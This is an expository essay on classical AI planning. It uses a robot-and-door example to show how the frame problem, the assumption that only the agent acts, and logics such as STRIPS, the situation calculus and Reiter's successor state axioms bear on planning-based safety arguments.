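# The assumption that only the agent acts: the frame problem, outside change and safety arguments built on planning

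## States, actions and the assumption that only the agent acts

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will take an agent, such as a warehouse robot or a program that tidies a disk, from its current situation to a desired one. A planner is a program that finds these actions by searching a model, without acting on the world. The model describes what the agent can do and what each action would change. If the search succeeds, the planner returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in that model.

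Planning is attractive for safety because people can check a plan before anyone carries it out. They can try to prove that the plan never passes through a harmful state. But the proof is about the model, and in the classical model only the agent changes anything. Nobody else in the model shuts a door, deletes a file or steps into the road. Textbooks mention this assumption in one line of a list of simplifications, and many papers leave it out because the notation already contains it.

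### A parcel, a robot and a door

The standard model is a *state-transition system*. It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a function γ (gamma) that takes a state and an action and gives the next state:

γ : S × A → S

γ is undefined for some state-action pairs because the action is impossible in that state. For example, a robot cannot put down a parcel it isn't carrying.

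Listing states one by one quickly becomes impractical, so planners describe a state by its *fluents*, which are facts about the world that can change over time, such as "the door is open". *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan's tutorial on one logic of action, also includes quantities such as the temperature in a room, but true-or-false facts are enough for most purposes. A state gives every fluent a value. An action has *preconditions*, the values it needs before it can start, and *effects*, the values it sets. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when that action starts and the last state satisfies the goal.

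Take a robot in a storeroom, with a parcel on the floor beside it. It must carry the parcel out to the corridor. The door between the two is closed at the start, and a person who works in the corridor may close it again at any time. Three fluents are enough: whether the door is open, whether the robot holds the parcel, and whether the robot is in the corridor. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The robot has three actions, all of which it can start only in the storeroom:

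- *Open* needs a closed door and an empty gripper, and makes the door open.
- *Pick up* needs an empty gripper, and puts the parcel in it.
- *Cross* needs an open door, and puts the robot in the corridor.

The plan is to open, pick up and cross.

| State | Action that leads to it | Door | Parcel | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | closed | on the floor | storeroom |
| s₁ | open | open | on the floor | storeroom |
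| s₂ | pick up | open | in the gripper | storeroom |
| s₃ | cross | open | in the gripper | corridor |

In symbols, s₁ = γ(s₀, open), s₂ = γ(s₁, pick up) and s₃ = γ(s₂, cross). The robot needs its gripper for the door handle, so it has to open the door before it picks up the parcel. This leaves the door open for one step while the robot is busy with something else. The table does not include the person in the corridor.

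### Why the door is still open

The row for s₂ can correctly list the door as "open" only if picking up a parcel does not close doors and nobody else closes this one in the meantime. Either condition can fail without the other.

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. For example, a formula might state only that picking up a parcel puts it in the gripper. In ordinary logic, that formula doesn't rule out the possibility that an open door swings shut when the parcel is picked up.

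One can write out the missing facts one at a time as frame axioms, but M actions and N fluents require almost M × N of them, according to *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The storeroom has nine pairs of action and fluent, three of which are real effects, so it needs six frame axioms. With 200 actions and 3,000 fluents, the number approaches 600,000. Planning programs don't need these axioms because they compute γ by copying the old state and overwriting only the fluents listed in the action's effects. Raymond Reiter found a compact counterpart in logic, and the encyclopedia entry treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

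The *sole-cause assumption* is that only the agent's own actions change the state. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists it among six simplifying assumptions at the start of its chapter *Planning with Certainty*, as "no exogenous events beyond the control of the agent". An *exogenous event* is a change caused by something other than the agent. Chrpa, Rytíř and Horčík (2020), who model planning with such events, include both unintentional acts of nature and the intentional actions of other agents. A draught slamming the storeroom door and a colleague shutting it are therefore both exogenous events. The textbook chapter lists "a single agent" as a separate assumption, though its line on exogenous events, read literally, already excludes the colleague's action. The phrase "sole cause" occurs in a 1994 paper about a software agent told not to destroy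 files.

The frame problem and the sole-cause assumption concern different parts of γ. The planner's answer to the frame problem is the copying rule, which carries over the values of fluents the action does not mention. The sole-cause assumption is in the inputs, which are a state and one of the agent's actions, with no input for what the colleague does. If the robot does nothing, γ has no action to apply, and the modelled world stays the same however long the robot waits.

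A model could therefore get every non-effect of every robot action right and still be wrong about the door at s₂. It can also be wrong when the sole-cause assumption holds, as it does if the robot is locked in an otherwise empty building. If the parcel is propping the door open, lifting it will close the door, an effect the model has left out.

Philosophers use "frame problem" for a broader problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines a robot that must save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot works through the consequences of pulling the wagon, and has just established that the walls will keep their colour when the bomb explodes. A third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones and never finishes. Dennett asks how any thinker picks out what matters, and he apologises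 to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over a term they had meant more narrowly. Two of his three robots fail because the bomb's timer runs while they are not acting, so the example concerns the assumption that only the agent acts as much as it concerns relevance. From here on, "frame problem" has only the narrow, technical sense.

### What can close the door, and what does

Putting the colleague into the model, by adding "person closes door" and its effect to the list of events, satisfies only the first of two claims that the prediction needs. *Completeness of causes* is the claim that the model lists every kind of action or event that can change a given fluent. *Completeness of occurrences* is the claim that the history under study contains every action and event that happens.

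The event calculus, the logic in Shanahan's tutorial, keeps the two apart on the page. One part of a theory describes what events do: Initiates(a, f, t) means that event a at time t makes fluent f true, and Terminates(a, f, t) that it makes f false. Another part is a narrative, made of statements Happens(a, t). Once an event has made a fluent true, it stays true until something "clips" it:

Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ for some event a and time t between t₁ and t₂, Happens(a, t) and Terminates(a, f, t)

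Suppose the robot opens the door at time 1, picks up the parcel at time 2 and crosses at time 3. The door is open at time 3 if nothing has clipped it since time 1. An event clips it if the event happens and has the effect of closing the door. The facts given so far rule out neither unlisted effects nor unlisted events, so picking up the parcel might close the door, or an unrecorded event at time 2.5 might have closed it.

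Shanahan fills both gaps with *circumscription*, a technique that makes a predicate true of as few things as the stated facts allow. He minimises Initiates and Terminates, which amounts to assuming that actions have no unexpected effects, and separately minimises Happens, which amounts to assuming that no unexpected events occur. He presents the whole construction as a solution to the frame problem, using the name more broadly than it is used above. But the solution needs both minimisations, because neither supplies the other's assumption.

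We can now add the colleague with Terminates(PersonCloses, DoorOpen, t). If we ignore draughts, the model then lists everything that can close the door. But the narrative still contains only the robot's three actions, so minimising Happens implies that nothing else took place. It follows that the door is open at time 3, and the plan passes the check. A model can therefore include the fact that people close doors, and the plan can still be evaluated as if nobody does. If we add Happens(PersonCloses, 2.5), the conclusion no longer follows, even though no sentence about what events do has changed.

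Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, makes the same distinction under other names. An explanation closure axiom lists the possible causes of a change, for example that if the wall has changed colour, somebody painted or wallpapered it. Action closure is the assumption that one knows all the relevant actions. Concluding that the wall has kept its colour requires both.

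The two also fail in different ways, as his examples show. If the blue paint turns green as it dries, he will correct his account of what painting does. If a prankster hiding in the closet repainted the wall red behind his back, he will correct his record of who did what, but not his list of causes, which already included paint.

Schubert considers the objection that claiming to know every relevant action requires something close to omniscience. He answers that practical certainty is enough, because the actions that matter usually happen within one room and a short time, and somebody there would notice them. In a story, readers can trust the narrator to leave out nothing important.

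No witness or narrator can report what happened during a plan that nobody has carried out yet, so Schubert makes the planner responsible for ruling out interference. The planner may arrange to be the only agent present, or to have only co-agents who follow its instructions or can at least be relied on not to interfere. This seems the most useful remark in the literature on the point, because it treats the assumption as something that someone has to make true, for example by locking the corridor or talking to the colleague. If nobody has done so, the assumption that nothing else happens is only a hope. How much assurance to require before calling something practically certain depends on how much harm a closed door would do.

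Schubert also explains why the assumption is easy to overlook. The situation calculus, an older logic, treats each situation as a function of the sequence of actions performed so far. It needs no separate axiom for action closure, because its notation cannot represent an action outside that sequence. In a notation where time runs independently of actions, an author has to write the assumption down. The function γ, like the situation calculus, builds the assumption into the notation.

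### The form of a planning-based safety argument

Ferguson (1995), in a thesis on joint planning by people and machines, proposed treating a plan as an argument that a course of action will achieve certain goals under certain conditions. Replacing the goals with a safety property gives the general form of a *planning-based safety argument*, an argument that an agent is safe because someone has checked its plan or policy against a model of the world. (A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state.) For the robot, the argument is as follows.

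1. Model: the three fluents, the three actions, the function γ and the starting state s₀.
2. Plan: open, pick up, cross.
3. Property: the robot never drives at a closed door.
4. Proof: in the model, the plan keeps the property. The robot drives only in the step *cross*, that step begins in s₂, and in s₂ the door is open.
5. Match: while the robot carries out the plan, the world behaves like the model.

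Conclusion: while the robot carries out the plan, it never drives at a closed door.

The sole-cause assumption affects both the model and the proof. In the model, γ has no argument for outside events. The proof is short because this leaves only one sequence of states to check. If the colleague can close the door at most once, either just after s₁ or just after s₂, the same plan has three possible histories, and in two of them the robot sets off towards a closed door.

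The match premise includes the assumption again, this time as a claim about the building. The premise is that the starting state is as described, the robot's actions have the effects listed for them, and nothing else changes the fluents the proof relies on. The last part depends on whether colleagues or draughts change those fluents, which even a careful proof cannot establish.

Suppose the colleague closes the door at 2.5. The model, the plan and the property are unchanged, and the proof is still valid for the model. Only the match premise has become false, but without it the argument gives no reason to believe the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since the colleague may open the door again in time.

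A sensible engineer would have the robot look at the door before it sets off. This makes the robot better, but the new program requires a new proof, which still assumes that the door stays open for the shorter interval between the look and the crossing.

Classical planners still have decent reasons to assume that only the agent acts. Working out every joint effect of the agent's actions and what everyone else might do is rarely feasible, and where surprises are rare and do little harm, the robot can stop and plan again. Replanning doesn't justify the assumption in a safety argument, because the surprises that matter there are the ones that do serious harm.

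However, the argument needs only a weaker form of the sole-cause assumption, that nobody closes this door after the robot opens it and before the robot crosses. The colleague may still switch on lights and move chairs. An explicit condition like this on what others may do is an *environment assumption*. Unlike the missing slot in γ, we can put it on a sign, ask the colleague to agree to it, or build it into the door as a latch.

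## The situation calculus: from frame axioms to a complete list of causes

Schubert remarked in 1994 that the situation calculus has no way to write down an action outside the plan. That describes the logic as planners came to use it, but the original version, in McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), allowed rain to make people wet and heavy bodies to fall without anybody doing anything. The sole-cause assumption was introduced in stages, first in one proof about a telephone call and then as a general rule in planning programs.

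### What could change in 1969

A *situation*, in their sense, is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so a theory gives only some facts about it. For example, the fluent raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. They also assume that a situation, together with the laws of motion, determines all later ones.

To write about later situations they use an operator F. F(π, s) means that some situation after s, at an unspecified time, satisfies the fluent π. Their first example is about rain:

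raining(x, s) ∧ at(p, x, s) ∧ outside(p, s) → F(wet(p), s)

The logic in "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969) did let the world change without an action. The paper gives two example formulas that contain no action. In the first, p will get wet if p is outside and it is raining where p is. The second is the law of falling bodies, which gives the height of a falling object t seconds later.

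In the first half of the paper, McCarthy and Hayes also allow other people to change the world. They treat it as a network of automata that exchange signals, with perhaps one automaton for each person in a room and others for the surroundings. An automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of its output signals would lead to it. They offer two definitions for networks that also receive signals from outside, and did not know which was preferable. The stricter one requires a single fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever arrives from outside, while the other lets the outputs depend on what the automaton receives.

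In either sense of *can*, the storeroom robot can't get its parcel into the corridor if the colleague is free to close the door before every attempt. This is a strict standard, but whether a plan works whatever others do is a good first question for a safety argument. McCarthy and Hayes drop the question in the second half of the paper, where they replace *can* with a function that makes proofs about plans easier to write.

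The function result(p, σ, s) gives the situation that results when person p carries out the action or strategy σ, starting in s. This definition allows other people to act at the same time. If a situation is the complete state of the universe, result(p, σ, s) has to include the effects of whatever everyone else did while p was acting.

The frame problem appears when McCarthy and Hayes try to use the function. Suppose p wants to talk to q, and plans to look up q's number and dial it. The premises are that p has a telephone and a phone book, that q is at home and in the book, that p learns a listed number by looking it up, and that dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. These premises don't prove that the plan works, because they establish only that q is at home and p has the telephone at the start, and both must still be true after the lookup. McCarthy and Hayes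 repair the proof by adding to the lookup axiom that q is still in the same place afterwards and that p still has the same things. These additions are the first frame axioms, and McCarthy and Hayes call them ad hoc.

The repaired axiom claims both that looking up a number doesn't move q and that q doesn't move for some other reason in the meantime. The first claim is an ordinary non-effect, but no fact about phone books can settle the second. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, makes this objection to frame axioms in general, because in real life nothing guarantees that the other party, or one's own possessions, will stay where they are while one consults a phone book.

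McCarthy and Hayes knew that the call could fail. They list a torn-out page, a deliberately inked-out number and a sudden incapacity of q among the possible causes. They sketch an operator "normally" to cover such exceptions, but warn that the sketch may prove useless. They also point out that many processes run at the same time, and that nobody yet had a formalism for proving parallel programs correct. They add a criticism drawn from Herbert Simon, that agents spend most of their time not acting, which their own logic did not distinguish from acting. The sole-cause assumption is therefore not part of the 1969 formalism, although the telephone proof depends on it.

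### Frame axioms and the two lists of STRIPS

For the storeroom, the statement that picking up the parcel leaves the door alone takes two frame axioms:

DoorOpen(s) → DoorOpen(result(Robot, PickUp, s))

¬DoorOpen(s) → ¬DoorOpen(result(Robot, PickUp, s))

Under the first axiom, an open door stays open, and under the second, a closed door stays closed. Each action needs both axioms for every fluent it doesn't affect, so the storeroom's six non-effects require twelve axioms. The total is roughly 2 × actions × fluents. With 100 of each, that is 20,000 axioms, minus the few that would contradict real effects. If the colleague closes the door while the robot is lifting the parcel, the first axiom is false, even though lifting the parcel didn't affect the door.

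Cordell Green had built a problem solver that needed such axioms. To plan a robot's route, it had to prove after every move that the boxes were still where they had been. In *STRIPS*, a technical note on a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) call this the more serious of two drawbacks in Green's approach. They instead attached two lists to each operator, their word for an action in the model. The *delete list* holds the facts to remove from the description of the world, and the *add list* holds the facts to put in.

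| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | robot in storeroom, gripper empty, door closed | door closed | door open |
| pick up | robot in storeroom, gripper empty | gripper empty, parcel on floor | parcel in gripper |
| cross | robot in storeroom, door open | robot in storeroom | robot in corridor |

Everything else carries over by the copying rule. Nilsson and Fikes used logic only for questions about a single state, such as whether an operator is applicable, and used a separate, "extra-logical" procedure to get from one state to the next. Fikes and Nilsson published the system the next year in *STRIPS* (1971), and the lists became the usual way to describe actions to a planner.

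With this rule, the sole-cause assumption applies to every fact at every step. A STRIPS operator such as goto(x, y) doesn't specify who acts, because only the robot does. STRIPS also has no counterpart to F, so it can't represent rain making someone wet.

In the 1970 note, the delete list is for facts that are no longer true, "or at least we cannot be sure that they are true". A cautious author could therefore put "door open" on the delete list of *pick up*, because the colleague may close the door during that step. The planner would then find no plan, since the robot can't reopen the door with a full gripper. That seems the right answer for this corridor and this colleague. But the author would have to guess what other people might do during each operator. Later planners also mostly treat a deleted fact as false, which turns "may have closed" into "has closed".

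### Persistence by default

STRIPS took the copying rule out of logic. Other researchers wanted to keep it there, as a default that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Circumscription, the technique that Shanahan uses to rule out unexpected effects and events, is a way to write such a default. VAL (1985), in *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem*, an abstract under its sender's login name, uses a predicate ab, for "abnormal". With f for a fluent and a for an action, the idea is:

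¬ab(f, a, s) → (f holds in s ↔ f holds in result(a, s))

One formula replaces the frame axioms: a fluent keeps its value through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action. Circumscribing ab, the predicate that marks these exceptions, keeps them to a minimum. In the abstract's example, three of six blocks are on the table and three are on the floor, and somebody puts a fourth block on the table. Only that block is abnormal, so the other five stay where they were.

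The same abstract reports a difficulty once there are several steps, because fewer exceptions at one step can mean more at another. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, constructed the example that made the difficulty famous, the *Yale shooting problem*. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. At the start Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded. Loading makes it loaded, and waiting has no stated effects. Firing a loaded gun leaves Fred dead, and the axiom for firing marks this as an exception for the fluent "alive". The facts allow two minimal models of the story:

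| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After firing | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model: gun loaded | no | yes | yes | yes | loading |
| Expected model: Fred alive | yes | yes | yes | no | firing |
| Other model: gun loaded | no | yes | no | no | loading, waiting |
| Other model: Fred alive | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |

Loading the gun is an exception in both models. In the expected model, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred, which is the second exception. In the other model, the second exception is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so firing it does nothing to Fred. Circumscription prefers one model to another only if the first model's exceptions are a proper subset of the second's. Neither set contains the other here, so both models are minimal, and circumscription doesn't imply that Fred is dead.

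Researchers considered the second model a defect, and it is one as a reading of the story, since nobody in the story touches the gun. But the model also accurately describes what happens if a bystander takes the bullets out during the wait. The logic doesn't represent the bystander, so the change appears as an effect of waiting. Ruling out the second model requires assuming that nothing happens while the agent does nothing.

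One of the two remedies in VAL's abstract is to give priority to avoiding early exceptions. In the shooting example, the two models first differ at the wait, where only the unexpected model has an exception. The remedy therefore selects the expected model, in which Fred dies.

Hanks and McDermott had concluded that none of the existing default logics was adequate for persistence. Kautz (1986) answered in *The Logic of Persistence* with a generalised form of circumscription. In the everyday example that opens the paper, Kautz sits in the office and infers that the car is in the parking lot because it was left there that morning.

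The *stolen car problem*, for which a test file from IBM (2005) cites Kautz's paper, shows how that inference can go wrong. The owner parks the car, two stretches of time pass, and the car is gone. The only recorded actions are two waits, and waiting doesn't remove a car, so an unseen event must have happened. The evidence doesn't show in which stretch it happened, but a rule that puts off exceptions for as long as possible always chooses the second.

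### Asking what could have caused the change

Schubert's paper of 1990 does without defaults. It builds on a proposal by Andrew Haas for worlds with a single agent who does one thing at a time, and uses explanation closure axioms like the one about the painted wall. For a robot that can let go of an object x in only two ways, the axiom is:

holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, s′) ∧ s′ = Result(a, s) → a = PutDown(x) ∨ a = Drop(x)

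To prove that the robot still holds a box after a walk, suppose that it doesn't. The axiom then implies that the walk was an act of putting down or dropping. Actions with different names are different actions, so this is a contradiction, and the robot still has the box. The proof uses no frame axiom about walking. Schubert argues that the list of causes is short because few actions change any given fluent, while a typical action leaves many fluents unaffected.

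Closure axioms also leave a question open when the facts don't settle it. Suppose the robot drops a cup, and a dropped cup breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether this one is. If we minimise change, we conclude that the cup doesn't break and therefore wasn't fragile. The closure axiom requires only that anything that breaks was dropped, which is compatible with either outcome.

Schubert gives a grimmer example in a footnote. A sniper is across the street from two adjacent windows, and only the first has its blinds drawn. A robot wants to be next to the first window and not next to the second. It starts near neither, so a default that facts persist would let it assume that walking to the first keeps it away from the second. The closure axiom doesn't permit this conclusion, because going to the first window may well bring the robot next to the second. This is an advantage for a safety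 argument, where assuming without grounds that nothing changed can be the most dangerous mistake in the proof.

The advantage extends only to the causes on the list. Schubert restricts the method to insulated, predictable worlds, "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes", and defines Result(a, s) as the state that follows if only the action a takes place. The sole-cause assumption, which in 1969 was a side effect of one axiom about phone books, is now part of the function's definition. Several agents can still act at once if their actions are treated as one composite action, such as a walk by the robot that starts together with a walk by a human, but the composite then has to include everything that matters. Schubert concedes that there are no uniform principles for deciding which agents are relevant to a situation and where its boundaries lie.

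Given that meaning, the copying rule of STRIPS is logically justified. Schubert calls it the "sleeping dog" strategy and proves, for an example domain, that looking up the most recent value of a fluent gives exactly the answers that the closure axioms imply.

### One axiom for each fluent

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined effects and explanations in a single formula for each fluent, the *successor state axiom*. In a 1998 discussion in ETAI's *News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, Eugenia Ternovskaia names Edwin Pednault, Haas and Schubert as the sources Reiter built on. Pednault had shown how to derive frame axioms systematically from descriptions of effects.

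Reiter writes do(a, s) for the situation after action a in situation s. The function has no separate argument for who acts, so the name of the action has to include them. For any fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) stand for all the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for all those under which a makes it false. The derivation has three premises.

1. Effects. If γ⁺(a, s), then F(do(a, s)). If γ⁻(a, s), then ¬F(do(a, s)).
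2. Completeness. If F was false in s and is true in do(a, s), then γ⁺(a, s). If F was true in s and is false in do(a, s), then γ⁻(a, s).
3. Consistency. γ⁺(a, s) and γ⁻(a, s) are never true together.

The successor state axiom is:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

F holds after a if and only if a makes F true, or F already held and a doesn't make it false. To derive the axiom from left to right, suppose F holds after a. If F was false before, completeness gives γ⁺. If F was true before, γ⁻ must be false, since otherwise F would have become false. For the other direction, γ⁺ gives F by the first premise. If F was true and γ⁻ is false, F stays true, because completeness requires γ⁻ for F to become false. Consistency keeps the new axiom from contradicting the negative effects in the first premise.

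A theory with 100 fluents now needs 100 of these axioms instead of the 20,000 frame axioms, plus one precondition axiom for each action and a general statement that actions with different names are different. The subtitle of Reiter's paper calls this "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Indirect effects are one difficulty, because whoever writes the axioms has to trace them by hand. If the parcel may be propping the door open, γ⁻ for the door must include the case in which the robot picks up a parcel that is propping it open.

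The second premise is the one to examine in a safety argument. Nothing in the logic checks it. The robot's own three actions include one that opens the door and none that closes it, so with those actions alone γ⁻ is never true and the axiom shrinks to:

DoorOpen(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Open ∨ DoorOpen(s)

It follows that a door, once open, stays open for ever. A reviewer who knows anything about doors will object, and a good feature of the format is that all the supposed causes are in one line where the reviewer can see them. A missing cause is much harder to notice in a pile of frame axioms. The repair is short:

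DoorOpen(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Open ∨ (DoorOpen(s) ∧ a ≠ PersonCloses)

Leaving draughts aside, the model now has completeness of causes for the door.

### The colleague is in the axiom but not in the plan

The robot's plan is still to open the door, pick up the parcel and cross. In Reiter's notation, the robot begins to cross in the situation do(PickUp, do(Open, S₀)), where S₀ is the starting situation. Open makes the door open, and only PersonCloses closes it, so the door is still open after PickUp. The plan therefore passes the check, as it did in the event calculus.

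Now write the colleague into the history:

do(PersonCloses, do(PickUp, do(Open, S₀)))

In this situation the door is closed and the precondition of *cross* fails. The same axioms prove both results without contradiction because the two terms describe different histories. When people choose a term, they assume that it lists everything that happened.

Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides, *KR & R* (2005), list several limitations of the basic situation calculus. It has only known actions, with no hidden ones by outsiders, and no two actions can occur at once. It also deals only with hypotheticals and cannot state that an action has occurred or will occur. The repaired theory therefore implies only that the door is open if exactly these actions occur in exactly this order. This conditional remains true however often the colleague closes the door. Reading it as a forecast is unsupported, because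 the theory does not imply that the colleague will stay away.

The word "situation" has changed its meaning. In 1969 it meant the complete state of the universe, which would include anything the colleague did, whether or not anyone had written it down. By 1998, in the ETAI discussion, Reiter was explaining it as a sequence of action occurrences. In his example, somebody switches a light off at time 1.41 and on at time 3.14. He writes that the light then stays on forever, provided that these "are the only actions to have occurred".

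Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, replied that it seems "quite unrealistic" to claim that any finite list contains all the actions that have occurred. For example, somebody's finger probably pushed the switch, and something was generating electricity.

Hayes's claim is right if taken literally, but the proof needs a weaker assumption than Reiter's proviso. The finger and the generator matter to the light only if one of them can turn it off. Likewise, if the door is open and none of the later actions satisfies γ⁻, the axiom implies that it stays open, however many actions there are. Schubert proves essentially the same result as a lemma: if a fluent's value differs before and after a plan, at least one step of the plan must be among the listed causes of that change.

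So the conditions in γ⁻ also list what others must not do while the robot relies on the open door, and an engineer can copy them into an environment assumption. A complete list of causes is therefore useful in practice, even though it doesn't make the plan safe. Forgetting a cause also means that nobody will think to ask people to refrain from it.

In the stolen car example, suppose only theft can remove a parked car, so that Parked(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Park ∨ (Parked(s) ∧ a ≠ Steal). The recorded history is two waits, so the axiom implies that the car is still there. Adding the observation that it is gone makes the theory inconsistent, and ordinary logic derives anything from an inconsistent theory. The error is in the history, which omits the theft, and not in the axiom.

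If we replace the recorded history with an unknown sequence of actions, the contradiction disappears and we can use the list of causes to infer what happened. The car was there at the start of the sequence and isn't there at the end, so the sequence contains a theft. The axiom doesn't determine when the theft happened, which is correct, because we have no evidence about the time.

### What the assumption buys

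Treating the plan as the whole history makes its outcome easy to compute. The method is *regression*, which replaces a question about a late situation with a question about an earlier one until only the starting situation is left. Take the question whether the door is open when the robot begins to cross:

DoorOpen(do(PickUp, do(Open, S₀)))

The right-hand side of the door's axiom, with PickUp as the action, gives:

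PickUp = Open ∨ (DoorOpen(do(Open, S₀)) ∧ PickUp ≠ PersonCloses)

The first part is false because the two actions have different names, and the last part is true for the same reason. This leaves DoorOpen(do(Open, S₀)). Another replacement gives Open = Open ∨ …, which is true whatever the starting situation. If the robot had skipped the first action, the question would have been DoorOpen(do(PickUp, S₀)), which reduces to DoorOpen(S₀). Somebody can check that by looking at the door at the start, and in the storeroom it is false.

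Each replacement removes one action. For simple axioms like this one, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan, and nobody has to write out the intermediate states. Regression handles the colleague's actions just as easily, as long as the history specifies when they occur. But if the colleague may or may not close the door once before each of n steps, there are 2ⁿ histories to check, or 1,048,576 for a plan of 20 steps. Many of these lead to the same state, and a good method will merge them, but the calculation no longer follows a single history.

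The assumption also lets a theorem prover find plans. In Green's system, as Nilsson and Fikes describe it, the goal of getting box B to place b becomes the theorem that there is a situation s in which B is at b. A constructive proof must produce such an s in the form of a sequence of actions applied to the starting situation, and that sequence is the plan. This requires an action in a given situation to lead to exactly one next situation, which Schubert gives as a reason for keeping Result a function.

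It also requires that the agent be able to perform every action in the theory. Suppose the colleague can open the door as well as close it, and we add PersonOpens to the causes of an open door. A theorem prover searching for a way to get the parcel into the corridor may now return the sequence PickUp, PersonOpens, Cross. This plan is valid according to the axioms, but the robot would pick up the parcel and wait for a colleague who doesn't know they are part of the plan. The 1969 function had an argument for the person acting, which would have shown who performed each step. Later versions restore the distinction by marking some actions as exogenous, so that a program can take them into account but can't choose them.

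## Robot programs that allow for outside events

James Allen and George Ferguson objected in 1994 that STRIPS and the situation calculus, as usually written, handle outside events and simultaneous actions poorly. Allen, Schubert and Ferguson (1997) repeat the objection in *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, the final report on their project at the University of Rochester. The usual formalisms require an action's definition to cover everything it changes, and they allow only one action at a time. But real actions take time, and some of their effects last only as long as the action does. Overlapping actions can help or obstruct each other, and outside changes occur regardless of what the agent has planned.

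Allen and Ferguson's own logic attaches facts and events to intervals of time. Suppose the storeroom door is open throughout an interval d, and the robot is crossing throughout an interval c. The crossing goes well if c lies within d:

start(d) < start(c) and end(c) < end(d)

The robot begins d by opening the door, but under the notation, anyone can end it, so the planner has to assume the second inequality to rely on the plan. Allen and colleagues accept this. They think virtually no plan is foolproof, and ask planners to make their assumptions explicit.

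This freedom requires more computing time. The Rochester group tested existing programs for reasoning about time on databases of train movements, the largest of which had 60,000 elements. The programs that reasoned about intervals failed at around 500 elements. This was one reason to see how much of the same work the situation calculus could do with some fixes.

### Splitting an action into a start and an end

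*Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a chapter of Reiter's textbook on the situation calculus, begins by conceding that the basic version has no way to represent actions that last or overlap. The first repair is small. The robot gets two instantaneous actions, StartCross and EndCross, in place of *cross*, and the crossing itself becomes a fluent:

Crossing(do(a, s)) ↔ a = StartCross ∨ (Crossing(s) ∧ a ≠ EndCross)

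Actions still happen one at a time, but the colleague's actions can now come between the robot's, in any order. Computer scientists call this *interleaving*. With the old *cross*, the robot was in the corridor as soon as it set off, so no history could include the door closing while the robot was halfway through the doorway. Now a history can include this, and we can define the accident as any situation in which Crossing is true and DoorOpen is false.

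Interleaving also covers actions that have an effect only in combination. The chapter describes a door with a spring handle, which opens only if somebody pushes it while holding the handle down. It also describes a hot and a cold tap that share a spout. Turning off the cold tap is harmless if the hot one is off, but burns your hand if the hot one is running. The taps are the more useful example for safety, because the harm from an action depends on what else is happening.

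In the storeroom model, *cross* requires an open door. If StartCross inherits that precondition, the robot never sets off towards a closed door in any history of the model, however often the colleague closes it. The proof of safety then succeeds because the preconditions rule out the accident. A real robot working through a list of motor commands will drive at a closed door, so StartCross should be possible whenever the motors could carry it out. EndCross can keep the open door as a precondition, because the robot can't get through a closed one.

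### Two actions at the same moment

Interleaving puts actions in some order even if they happen at the same time. This does no harm in the door example, because if the colleague closes the door just as the robot sets off, either order leads to the same accident. The standard example in which imposing an order changes the outcome is a duel. A duellist must be alive to shoot, so in any sequence the first shot prevents the second and only one duellist can die, whereas both die if they fire at the same time.

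*True concurrency* handles the duel by letting a situation grow by a set of simple actions instead of a single one. With c for the set, the door's axiom becomes:

DoorOpen(do(c, s)) ↔ Open ∈ c ∨ (DoorOpen(s) ∧ PersonCloses ∉ c)

Sets of actions raise what the chapter calls the precondition interaction problem. Two actions may each be possible, with preconditions that don't conflict, and still be impossible together. The chapter's example is an object starting to move left and right at the same time. Its axioms therefore make a set possible only if every member is possible, but they do not assert the converse, so whoever writes the axioms has to rule out the impossible combinations by hand. This is one reason the chapter recommends interleaving wherever it is sufficient.

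Suppose the storeroom doorway is wide enough for one, with the robot on one side and the colleague on the other. Either can enter if the doorway is empty, which it is now. Since both can step forward at the same time, an accurate model makes the set {StartCross, PersonEnters} possible and gives it a collision as its effect. An axiom that the set is impossible would be correct for a turnstile, but here it would remove the collision from the model, just as the inherited precondition removed the closed door.

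### Events that have to happen

The colleague may close the door or leave it alone, and the axioms permit both histories. But if the door has a mechanical closer that shuts it ten seconds after somebody opens it, a history in which the door is still open after twenty seconds is wrong, unless someone has interfered with the closer.

Reiter's *natural actions* represent changes of this sort. His own example is a falling ball, which must bounce when it reaches the floor unless somebody catches it first. The preconditions of a natural action contain the physical law, so DoorShuts(t) is possible only if the door is open and t is ten seconds after it opened. A new definition of a legal history makes these actions compulsory. A history may continue with a set of actions c only if every natural action that the laws predict is either in c or due later than c.

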